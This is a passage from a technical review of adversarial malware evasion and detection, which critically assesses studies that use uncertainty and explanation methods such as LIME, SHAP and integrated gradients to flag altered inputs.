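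A high AUC does not settle whether an alarm is usable. Two alarms can have the same AUC of 0.90 and be completely different in practice:

- Alarm A gives 90% of the adversarial files a higher score than every benign file, and the other 10% a lower score than every benign file. It can catch 90% of the attacks with no false alarms.
- Alarm B gives 10% of the benign files a higher score than every adversarial file, and the other 90% a lower score than every adversarial file. It catches nothing until it has flagged 10% of the benign files, or about 100,000 in this example.

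Uncertainty could easily behave like alarm B if a minority of unusual benign programs were more unfamiliar to the classifier than the attacks. Even if the scores for benign programs and attacks followed bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% would require an AUC of about 0.995, and doing so at 0.1% would require about 0.999. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends calculating AUC only over false-positive rates that a defender could tolerate, and reporting precision, the share of flags that are correct.

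### Detection at very low false-positive rates

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could improve ordinary malware detection at very low false-positive rates. They used five neural networks and five LightGBM models trained on SOREL-20M, and averaged the predictions of each group. The simplest of their three adjustments changes a file's score according to its uncertainty:

$$\hat y_{\text{adjusted}}=\hat y+\alpha_1u_{\text{epistemic}}+\alpha_2u_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

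Here $\hat y$ is the average prediction, and the two $u$ terms are the uncertainties. Nguyen and colleagues chose the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to maximise detection on a validation set at the target false-positive rate, then applied the resulting threshold to the test set. The table shows the share of malware detected in the test set.

| Target false-positive rate | Neural networks | Neural networks, adjusted | LightGBM | LightGBM, adjusted |
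|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 9.9% | 10.1% |

The paper's headline result is an increase in detection from 69% to 80% at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Nearly all of this increase comes from averaging five networks, since the ensemble reached 80.2% without the adjustment. The adjustment did bring the LightGBM ensemble closer to its target false-positive rate of 0.1%, lowering the actual rate from 0.149% to 0.109%.

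Nguyen and colleagues explain that the lower the target rate, the less a defender should trust an uncertain prediction. With this adjustment, a detector that must avoid false alarms may therefore need stronger evidence before it flags an uncertain file, whereas an attack alarm treats uncertainty itself as grounds for suspicion.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an estimate is unlikely to be accurate if the number of test files multiplied by the target rate is below 100. Their own test set had 4.2 million files, so the product is only 42 at a target rate of 0.001%. The unadjusted neural networks' 80.2% corresponds to 12 false positives among 2.8 million benign files. By the same rule, measuring an attack alarm at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would take at least 100,000 files.

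Researchers often choose the threshold on the test set itself, which assumes the defender already knows where to set it. Nguyen and colleagues found that this can distort the reported detection rate by more than 30%. Choosing the threshold on earlier data avoids the problem, but the number of alarms can then change as new data arrives. Herzog and colleagues reset each detector's threshold every month, using the previous six months of scores, so that it would flag about 400 apps. CADE's output probability still flagged 23.6% of incoming apps on average, about twice the planned 11.7%. In the million-file example, the same overshoot would increase false flags from 10,000 to about 20,000.

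## Do explanations account for evasive predictions?

Amich and Eshete tested whether explanations miss the features that an attacker changed. They altered files themselves and checked whether LIME or SHAP picked out the changes.

### Scoring an explanation against known changes

Suppose an attacker changes $P$ features of a malicious file and the classifier now calls it benign. An explanation of this decision gives $B$ of the changed features a weight towards "benign" and $M$ of them a weight towards "malicious". With two classes, Amich and Eshete's two measures for a single file reduce to

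$$\text{precision}=\frac{B}{P},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{M}{P}.$$

A changed feature with zero weight counts only in $P$, so precision and error do not always add up to 1. For example, if an attacker adds ten features and four push towards benign, five towards malicious and one has no effect, precision is 0.4 and error is 0.5, even though the file evades detection.

Amich and Eshete call a file highly correlated with its changes if it evades the classifier and its precision is above 0.5. The file in the example fails this test, but its explanation may still be perfect, because the measures count features and ignore the size of their weights. Suppose each of the four helpful features lowers the malware score by 0.20 and each of the five unhelpful ones raises it by 0.05. Together they lower the score by 0.55, and an explainer that reported these numbers would fully account for the evasion.

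Low precision can therefore mean either that the explainer missed the changes that mattered or that the attacker made many useless changes and the explainer correctly marked them as such.

### Behavioural and static features

The main dataset, CuckooTrace, has 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. Amich and Eshete ran each program in an isolated environment and recorded its behaviour as 1,549 yes-or-no features: 80 function calls, 559 system files and 910 loaded libraries. They trained five classifiers on these features. For static features they used EMBER, with the LightGBM classifier released alongside it and a deep neural network of their own. The eighth model was a neural network that classifies MNIST digit images. They used LIME to explain the malware classifiers' decisions and SHAP to explain the image network's.

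The simulated attacker knew which features a model used but not how the model worked. For malware, the attacker could only add to a file's features and stopped when the label flipped. The table also includes a second run with better-chosen changes.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy under attack | Highly correlated | Average error | Highly correlated, better-chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
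| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 6.1% | 34.6% | 33.0% | 92.0% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 21.8% | 35.0% | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 18.6% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 48.5% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 7.8% | 66.9% | 37.9% | 98.8% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 16.3% | 33.4% | 54.6% | 48.1% |
| EMBER | LightGBM | 56.1% | 95.0% | 7.5% | 99.6% |
| EMBER | Deep neural network | 12.1% | 96.7% | 4.9% | 97.8% |
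| MNIST | Image network | 33.1% | 44.3% | 49.4% | 64.5% |

In the first run, an average of 55% of samples were highly correlated with their changes, and Amich and Eshete emphasise the other 45%. But the rate varied widely by dataset, from 33% to 67% on CuckooTrace to 95% to 97% on EMBER, so LIME nearly always gave most of the changed static features a weight in the right direction. The average is low partly because five of the eight models used CuckooTrace. It would be 69% if the two malware datasets counted equally and the digits were excluded.

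The 95% published for LightGBM seems to be a share of the evading files only. The paper's formula divides by all altered files, but LightGBM still detected about 56% of those, so at most about 44% evaded it and the formula could not give a higher rate.

Amich and Eshete suggest that the static features are more sensitive to a single change than the behavioural ones. Whatever the reason, the evasive predictions on EMBER were largely explainable, which goes against the explanation hypothesis, at least in the sense of missed alterations.

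### Where the mismatch came from

Logistic regression is the most informative case on CuckooTrace. Like Drebin's classifier, it gives each feature a fixed weight, so the weights explain every decision exactly. Yet only 35% of its samples were highly correlated with their changes. Either the attacker added many features that did not help, or LIME got their directions wrong. Comparing LIME's weights with the model's own would have shown which, but the paper does not include that comparison.

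The second run suggests that useless changes were a large part of the problem. This time, Amich and Eshete used explanations of the unaltered files to choose which features to change. The rate for logistic regression rose from 35% to 96%. Across all eight models, the average rate rose from 55% to 81% and the average error fell from 36% to 16%. The attack also became more effective, and four of the five CuckooTrace classifiers no longer detected any of the altered files.

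Some of this improvement may be circular, since LIME both guided the changes and scored them. But the classifiers' labels show that the new changes were more effective. This is a problem for using missing explanations as a warning sign, because the more skilful attacker left clearer explanations than the less skilful one.

For the random forest and the extra-trees model, which also combines many randomised decision trees, the rate rose only to about 48%. Amich and Eshete suggest that LIME's linear model may be a poor fit for such complicated classifiers. If so, LIME would probably also give poor explanations of these two models' decisions on benign files.

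The extra-trees figures suggest another source of mismatch. In the second run, about 52% of the files had a precision of 0.5 or less, so at least half of the changed features in each of them did not push towards benign. This averages to at least 26% of the changed features across all files, yet the average error was only 1.2%. If the error figure is correct, LIME gave about a quarter of the changed features no weight. A cap on explanation length would have this effect, because features beyond the cap get zero weight even if they influence the classifier.

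A defender cannot use precision as an alarm, because computing it requires knowing what the attacker changed. For an unaltered file, $P$ is zero and precision is undefined, so it has no false-alarm rate on benign software. Precision also did not reliably separate successful attacks from failed ones. On several CuckooTrace classifiers, some altered files had high precision but were still detected.

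Amich and Eshete also worked only with feature vectors. Changing a real file can introduce the side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues describe. An attacker does not choose these features for their effect on the score, so counting them as changes might lower precision without making the classifier's decision harder to explain.

### Unsteady explanations of unaltered files

Before treating a strange explanation as a sign of an attack, a defender needs to know how strange explanations are when there is no attack. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explainers on four neural networks. Three detect malware, one each from Drebin's features, 135 features of PDF documents, and the sequence of instructions in Android apps. The fourth detects vulnerabilities in source code.

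Three of the explainers only need a model's outputs. LIME and SHAP are two of them. The third, LEMNA, works like LIME but combines several linear models. The other three use the network's internal calculations:

- Plain gradients measure how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the features.

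Warnecke and colleagues explained the same files three times and measured how many of the top ten features two runs shared. They used the top fifty for the instruction sequences, which are much longer.

| Explainer | Drebin features | PDF features | Android instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48% | 45% | 4% |
| LEMNA | 42% | 30% | 2% |
| SHAP | 26% | 41% | 1% |
| The three that use the network's internals | 100% | 100% | 100% |

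When LIME was rerun on the same file and network, fewer than half of the top features reappeared. LIME used 500 random variants per file, and more would probably have made its explanations more stable. On instruction sequences, almost none of the top features reappeared. A defender who sees an unstable LIME explanation therefore has little reason to suspect an attack. Amich and Eshete report much less variation for SHAP on a single MNIST digit, where the weights differed by about 1% over 100 runs, so stability depends heavily on the data and on the version of the explainer.

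The six explainers also often ranked quite different features highest for the same decision. To find out which were more accurate, Warnecke and colleagues removed the top features one after another and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer fell. They summarised the results for each explainer as the area under the confidence curve, where a lower area indicates a more accurate explanation. On Drebin's features the area was 0.45 for integrated gradients, 0.58 for LIME and 0.89 for SHAP, so removing the features that SHAP ranked highest reduced the network's confidence comparatively little.

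Amich and Eshete chose LIME partly because it did best in these results among the explainers that need only a model's outputs. Integrated gradients would have been more accurate and perfectly steady on their neural networks, but they do not work on decision trees, which have no gradients.

Even a perfectly stable explanation method can give noticeably different explanations for networks that behave similarly. Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the Drebin network and explained them all with layer-wise relevance propagation. The imitations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original. Imitations of the PDF network shared about 55%.

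The explanation methods differ even more in speed than in accuracy. Explaining one Android app took about 9 seconds with SHAP, 0.03 seconds with LIME and 0.008 seconds with layer-wise relevance propagation. On the same server, explaining a million apps would take 105 days with SHAP and less than two and a half hours with layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Benign decisions with empty explanations

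Explainers such as LIME and SHAP have particular trouble with benign files. They switch features off at random and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. Only a few features make an app look malicious, while many make it look benign. Switching off features of a benign app therefore rarely changes the prediction to malicious, and without such changes the explainer cannot estimate which features matter. In one of Warnecke and colleagues' examples, SHAP gave every feature of a benign Android app a weight of zero.

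By one estimate, an explainer needs at least 5% of its variants to get the opposite label, and even this is only sometimes enough. Only 31% of the benign apps in the Drebin data reached that level. An alarm that treated an empty explanation as suspicious could therefore flag more than two thirds of benign apps.

Adversarial malware might be easier to explain than benign software. An altered app still contains its malicious features, so switching off some of the added features may turn the label back to "malicious" and give LIME the contrast between labels that it needs. This should happen most often when the attacker stopped just past the decision boundary. Warnecke and colleagues did not test altered apps, so this is only a prediction, but it is the opposite of what the explanation hypothesis implies.

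### Recovering added permissions

Lu and Thing, in *PhilaeX* (2022), also checked explanations against known changes, but on Android. Their explainer, PhilaeX, looks for a core set of features that leaves the classifier about 50% confident. It then finds other features that individually push towards the classifier's actual answer, and fits a linear model to weight both groups.

The test used two classifiers trained on Drebin apps: a support vector machine and BERT, a neural network designed for text. The attacker knew the features, could see the classifier's score, and could only add permissions to the feature vector. The attacker aimed to make the classifier highly confident that the malware was benign, unlike the attacker in CuckooTrace. Lu and Thing produced about 500 altered vectors for each classifier from 200 malicious apps. They then counted how many added permissions got a positive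 weight, meaning one towards the classifier's wrong answer. This is the same as Amich and Eshete's precision, except that Lu and Thing varied the pass mark from 0% to 90% instead of fixing it at 50%.

For the support vector machine, nearly all of PhilaeX's explanations passed when the pass mark was below 40%, and PhilaeX did better than LIME and SHAP in that range. The results for BERT were less clear, and PhilaeX's advantage held only for pass marks below 20%. Lu and Thing explained BERT indirectly, using a support vector machine trained to imitate it. This substitute gave nearly the same labels as BERT but may have based them on different features.

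These results show that an explainer can recover a good part of the alterations even when the classifier is wrong with high confidence, but not that an analyst could tell which features an attacker had added. At a pass mark of 40%, an explanation can miss more than half of the added permissions and still pass. The count also ignores unchanged features, so an explainer that gave *every* feature a positive weight would get a perfect score. A test for practical use would have to hide the changes from the analyst and count the unchanged features that the explanation wrongly flags.

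### When the reason is clear but senseless

An explanation can account for an evasion and still give a reason that makes no sense as a way to detect malware. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, found such a reason in a version of MalConv that reads the first megabyte of a Windows file. They used integrated gradients, which give feature $i$ of an input $x$ the attribution

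$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $x'$ is a neutral input called the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$. As the baseline, Demetrio and colleagues chose an empty file, to which MalConv gave no malware score. A file full of zeros would have been a worse choice because MalConv gave it a 20% chance of being malicious.

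The explanations of unaltered malware gave more weight to the file's headers than to its other parts. Even the DOS header, a leftover from an older operating system, received some weight, although Windows uses only two values in it and the rest is much the same in every program. Demetrio and colleagues conclude that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the parts that hold code and data. Their own breakdown is less extreme than that conclusion, since the code section also had a large influence.

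The researchers then altered only unused bytes in the DOS header of 60 malicious files, with full access to the MalConv network. MalConv classified 52 of the altered files as benign. The explanations of the unaltered files had already pointed to this weakness, so developers have good reason to examine them. But MalConv's reasons were senseless even before the attack, so an alarm for senseless reasons would also have gone off for ordinary malware.

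The same is true of other detectors. Warnecke and colleagues found that the Android network classified several apps as benign because they used a touchscreen, appeared in the phone's app menu and requested internet access, all of which are common in malware too. The PDF network relied partly on the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document and heavily on the presence of JavaScript, which occurred in 88% of the malicious documents and about 6% of the benign ones. JavaScript is a sensible clue, but relying on so few clues makes a detector easier to evade.

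*The Road Less Traveled* (Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti, 2025) uses about 15,600 files to study a network that treats a malware file as a greyscale picture, with one pixel per byte. The network sorts malware into 15 families and has no "benign" class, so its mistakes are not evasions in the sense used here. Brosolo and colleagues packed the files with a common tool or replaced some instructions with equivalent ones, then compared the network's results and its explanations. Neither change was designed to fool this particular network.

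Replacing instructions lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 87.8% to 84.7%, and left the explanations almost unchanged. Packing lowered F1 to 35.7%. Only about a quarter of the files could be packed, and four families had no packable files, so the packed and unpacked scores do not cover the same mix of malware. Training on some packed files raised F1 on packed malware to 51.1%.

The explanations made the network's failure on packed files fairly easy to understand. On unpacked files, the network relied mostly on the top of the image, where the header is. Packing changes the header and most of the file but copies any data appended at the end. On packed files, the network relied instead on the bottom of the image, which still resembled what it had seen before.

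By contrast, the explanations for one unaltered family, Lamer, showed no recognisable pattern, even though the network classified it reasonably well. Kaspersky, the security company whose labels the dataset uses, groups files under Lamer by their techniques, so the files may not look alike. Brosolo and colleagues judged all these patterns by eye, but in their data the explanations could make sense of some wrong predictions and not of some correct ones.

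### Evenly spread attributions

Explanations may be more useful for choosing a classifier than for checking individual files. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that an attacker can easily fool a classifier that relies on a few features by changing a few of them. The attacker should have to change more features if the classifier's attributions are spread evenly over many.

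One of their measures of evenness sorts the attributions $r$ of $m$ features by size and computes $F(k)$, the share of the total that belongs to the $k$ largest:

$$\mathcal E=\frac{2}{m-1}\left[m-\sum_{k=1}^{m}F(k)\right].$$

If three features have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $F$ is 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so $\mathcal E$ is 0.5. $\mathcal E$ would be 1 if the three shares were equal and 0 if one feature had a share of 1.

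Melis and colleagues trained five classifiers on Drebin's features, using the original Drebin apps and a newer collection from 2014 to 2016. They attacked each classifier with full knowledge of it, but only added features to the apps' feature vectors. For each malicious app, they measured how well the classifier held up as more features were added, and compared this with how evenly its attributions for that app were spread across features. The table shows the correlation between the two, with attributions computed by integrated gradients. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

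| Classifier | Drebin apps | Newer apps |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| SecSVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Apps with more even attributions were harder to disguise, though the relationship was weaker on the newer apps and almost absent for ridge regression. The correlation also depended heavily on the explainer. With plain gradients, the correlation for the curved support vector machine was 0.04 on the Drebin apps and −0.78 on the newer ones, so the same measure could have misled a developer.

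SecSVM is a linear classifier that keeps its weights even by limiting the size of each one. With a typical limit of 0.25, each added feature can lower an app's score by at most 0.25, so malware that scores 5 points above the threshold needs at least 20 additions to evade detection. On both datasets, an attacker needed more than 20 additions on average to fool SecSVM. However, SecSVM detected slightly less malware when there was no attack.

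Spreading weight across more features makes a classifier harder to evade, but it may also make its decisions harder for an analyst to understand, whether or not anyone has attacked it. For one app that secretly sent text messages to premium numbers, the curved support vector machine gave the permission to send texts about 10% of the total weight, roughly three times as much as its tenth-ranked feature. SecSVM gave each of its top ten features between 3.4% and 3.5%, so an analyst could not tell from the list which mattered most.

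## Detectors built on feature attributions

Amich and Eshete's precision cannot be used to detect attacks, because computing it requires knowing what the attacker changed. Other researchers have avoided this problem by checking only whether an input's attributions look unusual, which a defender can do for any incoming file. Most of this work is on images. Of the six studies below, two include malware, and both altered feature vectors rather than working files.

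### Unusual is not the same as unexplainable

The claim that adversarial inputs have unusual attributions is weaker than the claim that nobody can explain the classifier's decisions on them. An explanation can be accurate and easy to understand but still unusual. Suppose an attacker adds 60 common, harmless features to a malicious app, and the explanation correctly lists all 60 as reasons for the "benign" label. If a typical benign app has about ten such reasons, a detector could flag this one for having too many, but an analyst could easily see why the classifier was fooled. An analyst learns nothing from an empty explanation, but it is not unusual if many benign apps have one too.

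A detector that catches attacks by flagging unusual attributions would show that attacks leave a trace in the attributions. It would not show that the explanation fits poorly, misses the alterations or gives senseless reasons. A trace is enough to raise an alarm, and the defender doesn't have to judge whether the reasons make sense, which is nearly impossible with EMBER's hashed features. But whether attributions are unusual depends on what the defender compares the file with, and a new malware family or a packed benign program might also have unusual attributions.

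### SHAP signatures

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) starts from the idea that image classifiers rely on both robust patterns, such as a car's wheels, and fragile patterns that people don't notice. A small alteration can change the fragile patterns but leaves the robust ones mostly intact, so the importance of each kind should differ between normal and adversarial images.

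To test this, they applied SHAP to the units of the network's last hidden layer instead of the pixels. These units respond to high-level patterns. SHAP gives each unit one weight for each class, and the list of weights is the image's signature. Their CIFAR-10 network had 64 such units and ten classes, so a signature had 640 numbers, while on MNIST a signature had 1,280. In one example, the signatures of ordinary car images had five distinctive rows. The signature of a car image altered to be classified as a cat kept two of those rows and gained part of a pattern typical of cats.

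The detector is a small neural network that takes signatures as input. For CIFAR-10, Fidel and colleagues trained it on about 19,500 normal and 10,100 adversarial images, and tested it on about 9,300 other normal images and 8,000 other adversarial ones. Its AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. They then left one type of attack at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on that type. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973. But they counted versions of the same attack algorithm that used different distance measures as separate types, so the training data could still include close variants of the attack they left out.

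It is unclear how much SHAP contributed to these results. The 640 numbers in a signature are all calculated from the outputs of 64 units, so they contain no information beyond those outputs. A detector trained directly on the 64 outputs might have done as well, but Fidel and colleagues did not report one. For a malware classifier with two classes, half of each signature would be redundant. The probabilities of "benign" and "malicious" add up to 1, so each unit's SHAP value for one class is the negative of its value for the other.

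Fidel and colleagues compare their detector with uncertainty only by quoting the average AUC of 0.855 that Feinman and colleagues published for CIFAR-10. That figure came from different attacks and, as Fidel and colleagues point out, a weaker classifier, so it does not show which detector is better.

### The spread of leave-one-out attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, used a simpler kind of attribution. The leave-one-out attribution of pixel $i$ is the drop in the predicted class's probability when that pixel is set to zero:

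$$\phi_i(x)=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{(i)}),$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $x_{(i)}$ is the image without pixel $i$. These attributions were more spread out for adversarial images than for natural ones. The researchers measured the spread by the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles.

The basic detector flags any image whose range exceeds a threshold. This works for adversarial images near the decision boundary, but not for those the network misclassifies with high confidence. The full detector, ML-LOO, therefore also measures how much removing each pixel changes the output of units in the network's middle layers, where Yang and colleagues expected some uncertainty to remain. It combines the ranges using logistic regression. For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 originals, then tested it on the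 same number of new images.

For one CIFAR-10 network, the table compares ML-LOO with Feinman and colleagues' detector, which combines dropout uncertainty with a density estimate. The last two columns give the share of adversarial images caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | AUC, uncertainty and density | AUC, ML-LOO | Caught, uncertainty and density | Caught, ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
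| Single step | 0.673 | 0.997 | 4% | 82% |
| Many steps within a fixed limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 54% | 96% |
| Carlini and Wagner's smallest change | 0.623 | 0.995 | 1% | 86% |
| Few pixels changed | 0.614 | 0.981 | 1% | 46% |

This is the most direct comparison between attributions and uncertainty in these studies, and attributions did far better. But the comparison may not be fair, because Yang and colleagues don't list the uncertainty detector among those they trained on examples of each attack. Feinman and colleagues had originally trained theirs that way.

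ML-LOO's performance depended heavily on the attacks used to train it. When the researchers trained it only on Carlini and Wagner's attack, its AUC against the single-step attack fell from 0.997 to 0.796. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 4% of those images instead of 82%. Against the multi-step attack, it detected 21% instead of 96%. Its AUC was above 0.99 against two other attacks that, like Carlini and Wagner's, search for small changes.

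Varying the attacker's confidence had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on images that the network misclassified with a mixture of confidence levels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 87% of new high-confidence images, 25% of mixed-confidence ones and 12% of low-confidence ones. The uncertainty detector caught only 52%, 4% and 1%, respectively.

ML-LOO would not work on Drebin's features without changes. Nearly all of an app's 545,000 features are already zero, so setting them to zero has no effect. The interquartile range of the attributions would therefore be zero whether or not an attacker had altered the app. A defender could measure the spread over only the features an app contains, but Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO only on images.

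### How PASA works

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) measures how adding random noise to an input changes its prediction and attributions. It calculates attributions with integrated gradients, which are deterministic, unlike LIME.

If $x$ is the input and $x'$ is a noisy copy, the two statistics are

$$\delta_1=\lVert Z(x')-Z(x)\rVert_1,\qquad \delta_2=\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x')-\mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert_1 .$$

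$Z$ is the list of numbers that the network computes just before converting them to probabilities, and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the list of attributions. The double bars mean that the absolute differences are added up. The defender sets up the detector in seven steps:

1. Choose a low starting level of noise.
2. Add noise to a set of benign inputs, here meaning unaltered ones, and calculate both statistics for each. Bhusal and colleagues used 5,000 inputs per dataset.
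3. Find the thresholds that would flag 1%, 5% or 10% of a separate set of benign inputs.
4. Use these thresholds on a validation set that contains both benign and adversarial inputs, and record how well they separate the two.
5. Raise the noise level slightly.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5.
7. Keep the noise level and thresholds that worked best.

For each new input, the defender adds noise at the chosen level, calculates both statistics and compares them with the thresholds. The paper gives two incompatible rules for the final decision. In one passage, the defender rejects an input if either statistic fails its threshold, and in another, the defender accepts it if either one passes. The first rule would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

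Bhusal and colleagues call PASA unsupervised because its thresholds come from benign inputs, but step 4 needs adversarial examples to set the noise level. The defender may also need such examples to know whether high or low sensitivity to noise is suspicious. On MNIST, noise changed the network's output more for adversarial images than for benign ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs), it changed the output less. The researchers explain that benign colour images tend to lie near a decision boundary, while a strong attack moves an image so far past the boundary that a little noise makes no difference. Unusual stability is therefore the warning sign on these three datasets, which fits the earlier finding that strong attacks on images often leave uncertainty low.

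The two statistics also overlap. For a network with only one layer of weights $w$, integrated gradients reduce to

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\bigl[F(x)-F(u)\bigr]\,\frac{w_i(x_i-u_i)}{\sum_j w_j(x_j-u_j)},$$

where $F$ is the output and $u$ is the neutral baseline. Each feature gets a share of the total change in output. Bhusal and colleagues infer that noise changes the attributions roughly in proportion to how much it changes the prediction. If that held exactly, the attributions would add nothing. In practice, it depended on the network. On one CIFAR-10 network, the change in prediction was the better signal. On another, the change in attributions alone did almost as well as both together. On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than either one.

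### PASA on images

The table shows PASA's average AUC over 14 combinations of attack and strength. The third column is for a version of the attribution-spread detector that applies integrated gradients, uses only the output layer and needs no adversarial training examples. The last column gives the best average among all four rival detectors, including the one in the third column.

| Dataset and network | PASA | Spread of attributions | Best rival |
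|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Using the spread of attributions to detect attacks worked about as well as guessing on most of the colour images. ML-LOO's success in its own tests must therefore owe a lot to its use of the middle layers, to leave-one-out attributions or to training on the attack it was tested against.

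PASA's performance varies widely between attacks, which its averages don't show. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign images, PASA caught every image altered by a many-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 25% of its full range. When the limit was 3%, it caught only 13%. Against a version of the attack that kept the overall change small, its AUC was 0.59. PASA works best against large alterations, which are also the easiest for a person to notice. Bhusal and colleagues list its weakness against small ones as a limitation.

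### PASA on network traffic

PASA's only test on security data used CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of benign and hostile network traffic. The classifier under attack was a small neural network with 99% accuracy. Against five attacks, PASA had an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the detector based on the spread of attributions. Bhusal and colleagues left out the other three detectors because they don't suit this kind of data. One of them relies on changes in the predicted probabilities when noise is added, and with only two classes the changes were negligible.

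These results are better than most of the image results, but they are less informative about practical use. The attacks changed feature values directly, and the researchers warn that some of the altered records may not correspond to any possible traffic. Such records could be easier to detect than real attacks. The paper also reports only AUCs for this dataset, not detection rates at low false-positive rates, and does not separate benign traffic from unaltered hostile traffic.

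PASA would need a different kind of noise for a classifier such as Drebin, whose features are always 0 or 1, because adding a small random number to them produces values that no app can have. A defender could switch random features on or off instead, but nobody knows whether this would affect benign and adversarial apps differently.

A result obtained with one attribution method may not carry over to another, because the methods can disagree about which features are important. A related poster, *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), compared six methods on a neural network that detects malicious PDFs. Their lists of the ten most important features differed considerably. A malware expert thought the average position of a document's images should come first, but only two of the six methods, one of them integrated gradients, ranked it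 there.

### Graphs of a network's internal computation

The two studies that include malware use a record of the network's internal calculation instead of attributions for its inputs. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) turns each prediction into a graph whose nodes are the network's active units and whose edges are the weights that connect them. A second neural network learned to distinguish graphs of adversarial inputs from graphs of unaltered ones with 99% accuracy.

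DeepProv uses these graphs mainly to repair the original network. It switches off units that are active only under attack and moves the outputs of other affected units towards their usual values. The researchers tested it on two malware classifiers, one trained on EMBER and one on the CuckooTrace data that Amich and Eshete used. The attacker knew which features each classifier used, but not how it worked. The attack added features to the vector until the label flipped.

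| Classifier | Accuracy under attack, before and after repair | Ordinary accuracy, before and after repair | Accuracy under attack with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.05%, then 84.3% | 94.9%, then 94.6% | 86.3% |
| CuckooTrace | 52.6%, then 87.9% | 95.4%, then 95.0% | 90.1% |

The repair recovered most of the lost accuracy with little downside, although an existing form of adversarial training did slightly better. The attack must therefore have left a usable trace inside both networks. But the researchers tested each malware repair on the same attack they had used to design it.

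In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Hailemariam and colleagues (2026) use similar graphs to flag adversarial inputs. They again trained a graph-reading network on labelled examples and tested it on the same kinds of malware classifier, with one feature-space attack for each. Both detectors were 100% accurate and had an AUC of 1. Yet the same table lists a detection rate of 0% at a false-positive rate of 1%, where perfect separation should give 100%. Ben Hmida and colleagues explain that this measure can become unreliable when the scores separate almost perfectly, and advise readers to rely on the other measures.

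The zeros are probably a calculation error, but a perfect result against a single known attack is still weak evidence. If the attack tends to add the same features, a much simpler detector based on the feature vector might also detect it. The paper compares NeuroTrace with only one other detector, which also uses graphs, and only on images. It includes no uncertainty baseline, and its malware results do not distinguish benign software from ordinary malware.

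On CIFAR-10, NeuroTrace caught between 89% and 99% of adversarial images when the training and test images came from the same attack. The false-positive rate was 1%, or two false alarms among 200 unaltered test images. In a harder test, the researchers trained on attacks with full access to the classifier and tested on attacks without it, then did the reverse. Accuracy was at least 96.7%. The percentages published for these tests are all consistent with counts out of 30 or 60, so each test probably used only 30 adversarial and 30 unaltered images, in which case a single false alarm would make the false-positive rate 3.3%.

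NeuroTrace is also slow. Recording one graph from the EMBER classifier took 25 seconds and used 6 megabytes on average. At that rate, a million files would take about 285 days and fill 6 terabytes. Elsewhere, the paper reports 5 to 10 milliseconds per file and does not explain the difference. Ben Hmida and colleagues recommend the method mainly for audits and investigations after an incident.

### SHAP drift in intrusion detection

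In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) tested whether an attack changes SHAP explanations of network traffic. They trained two recurrent neural networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which read data in order, to classify groups of five consecutive connections as normal traffic or one of nine types of attack. Both networks were about 96% accurate. Altering the feature values in a single step reduced accuracy to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU.

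The main statistic is drift, the average absolute difference between the SHAP values of an input before and after the alteration:

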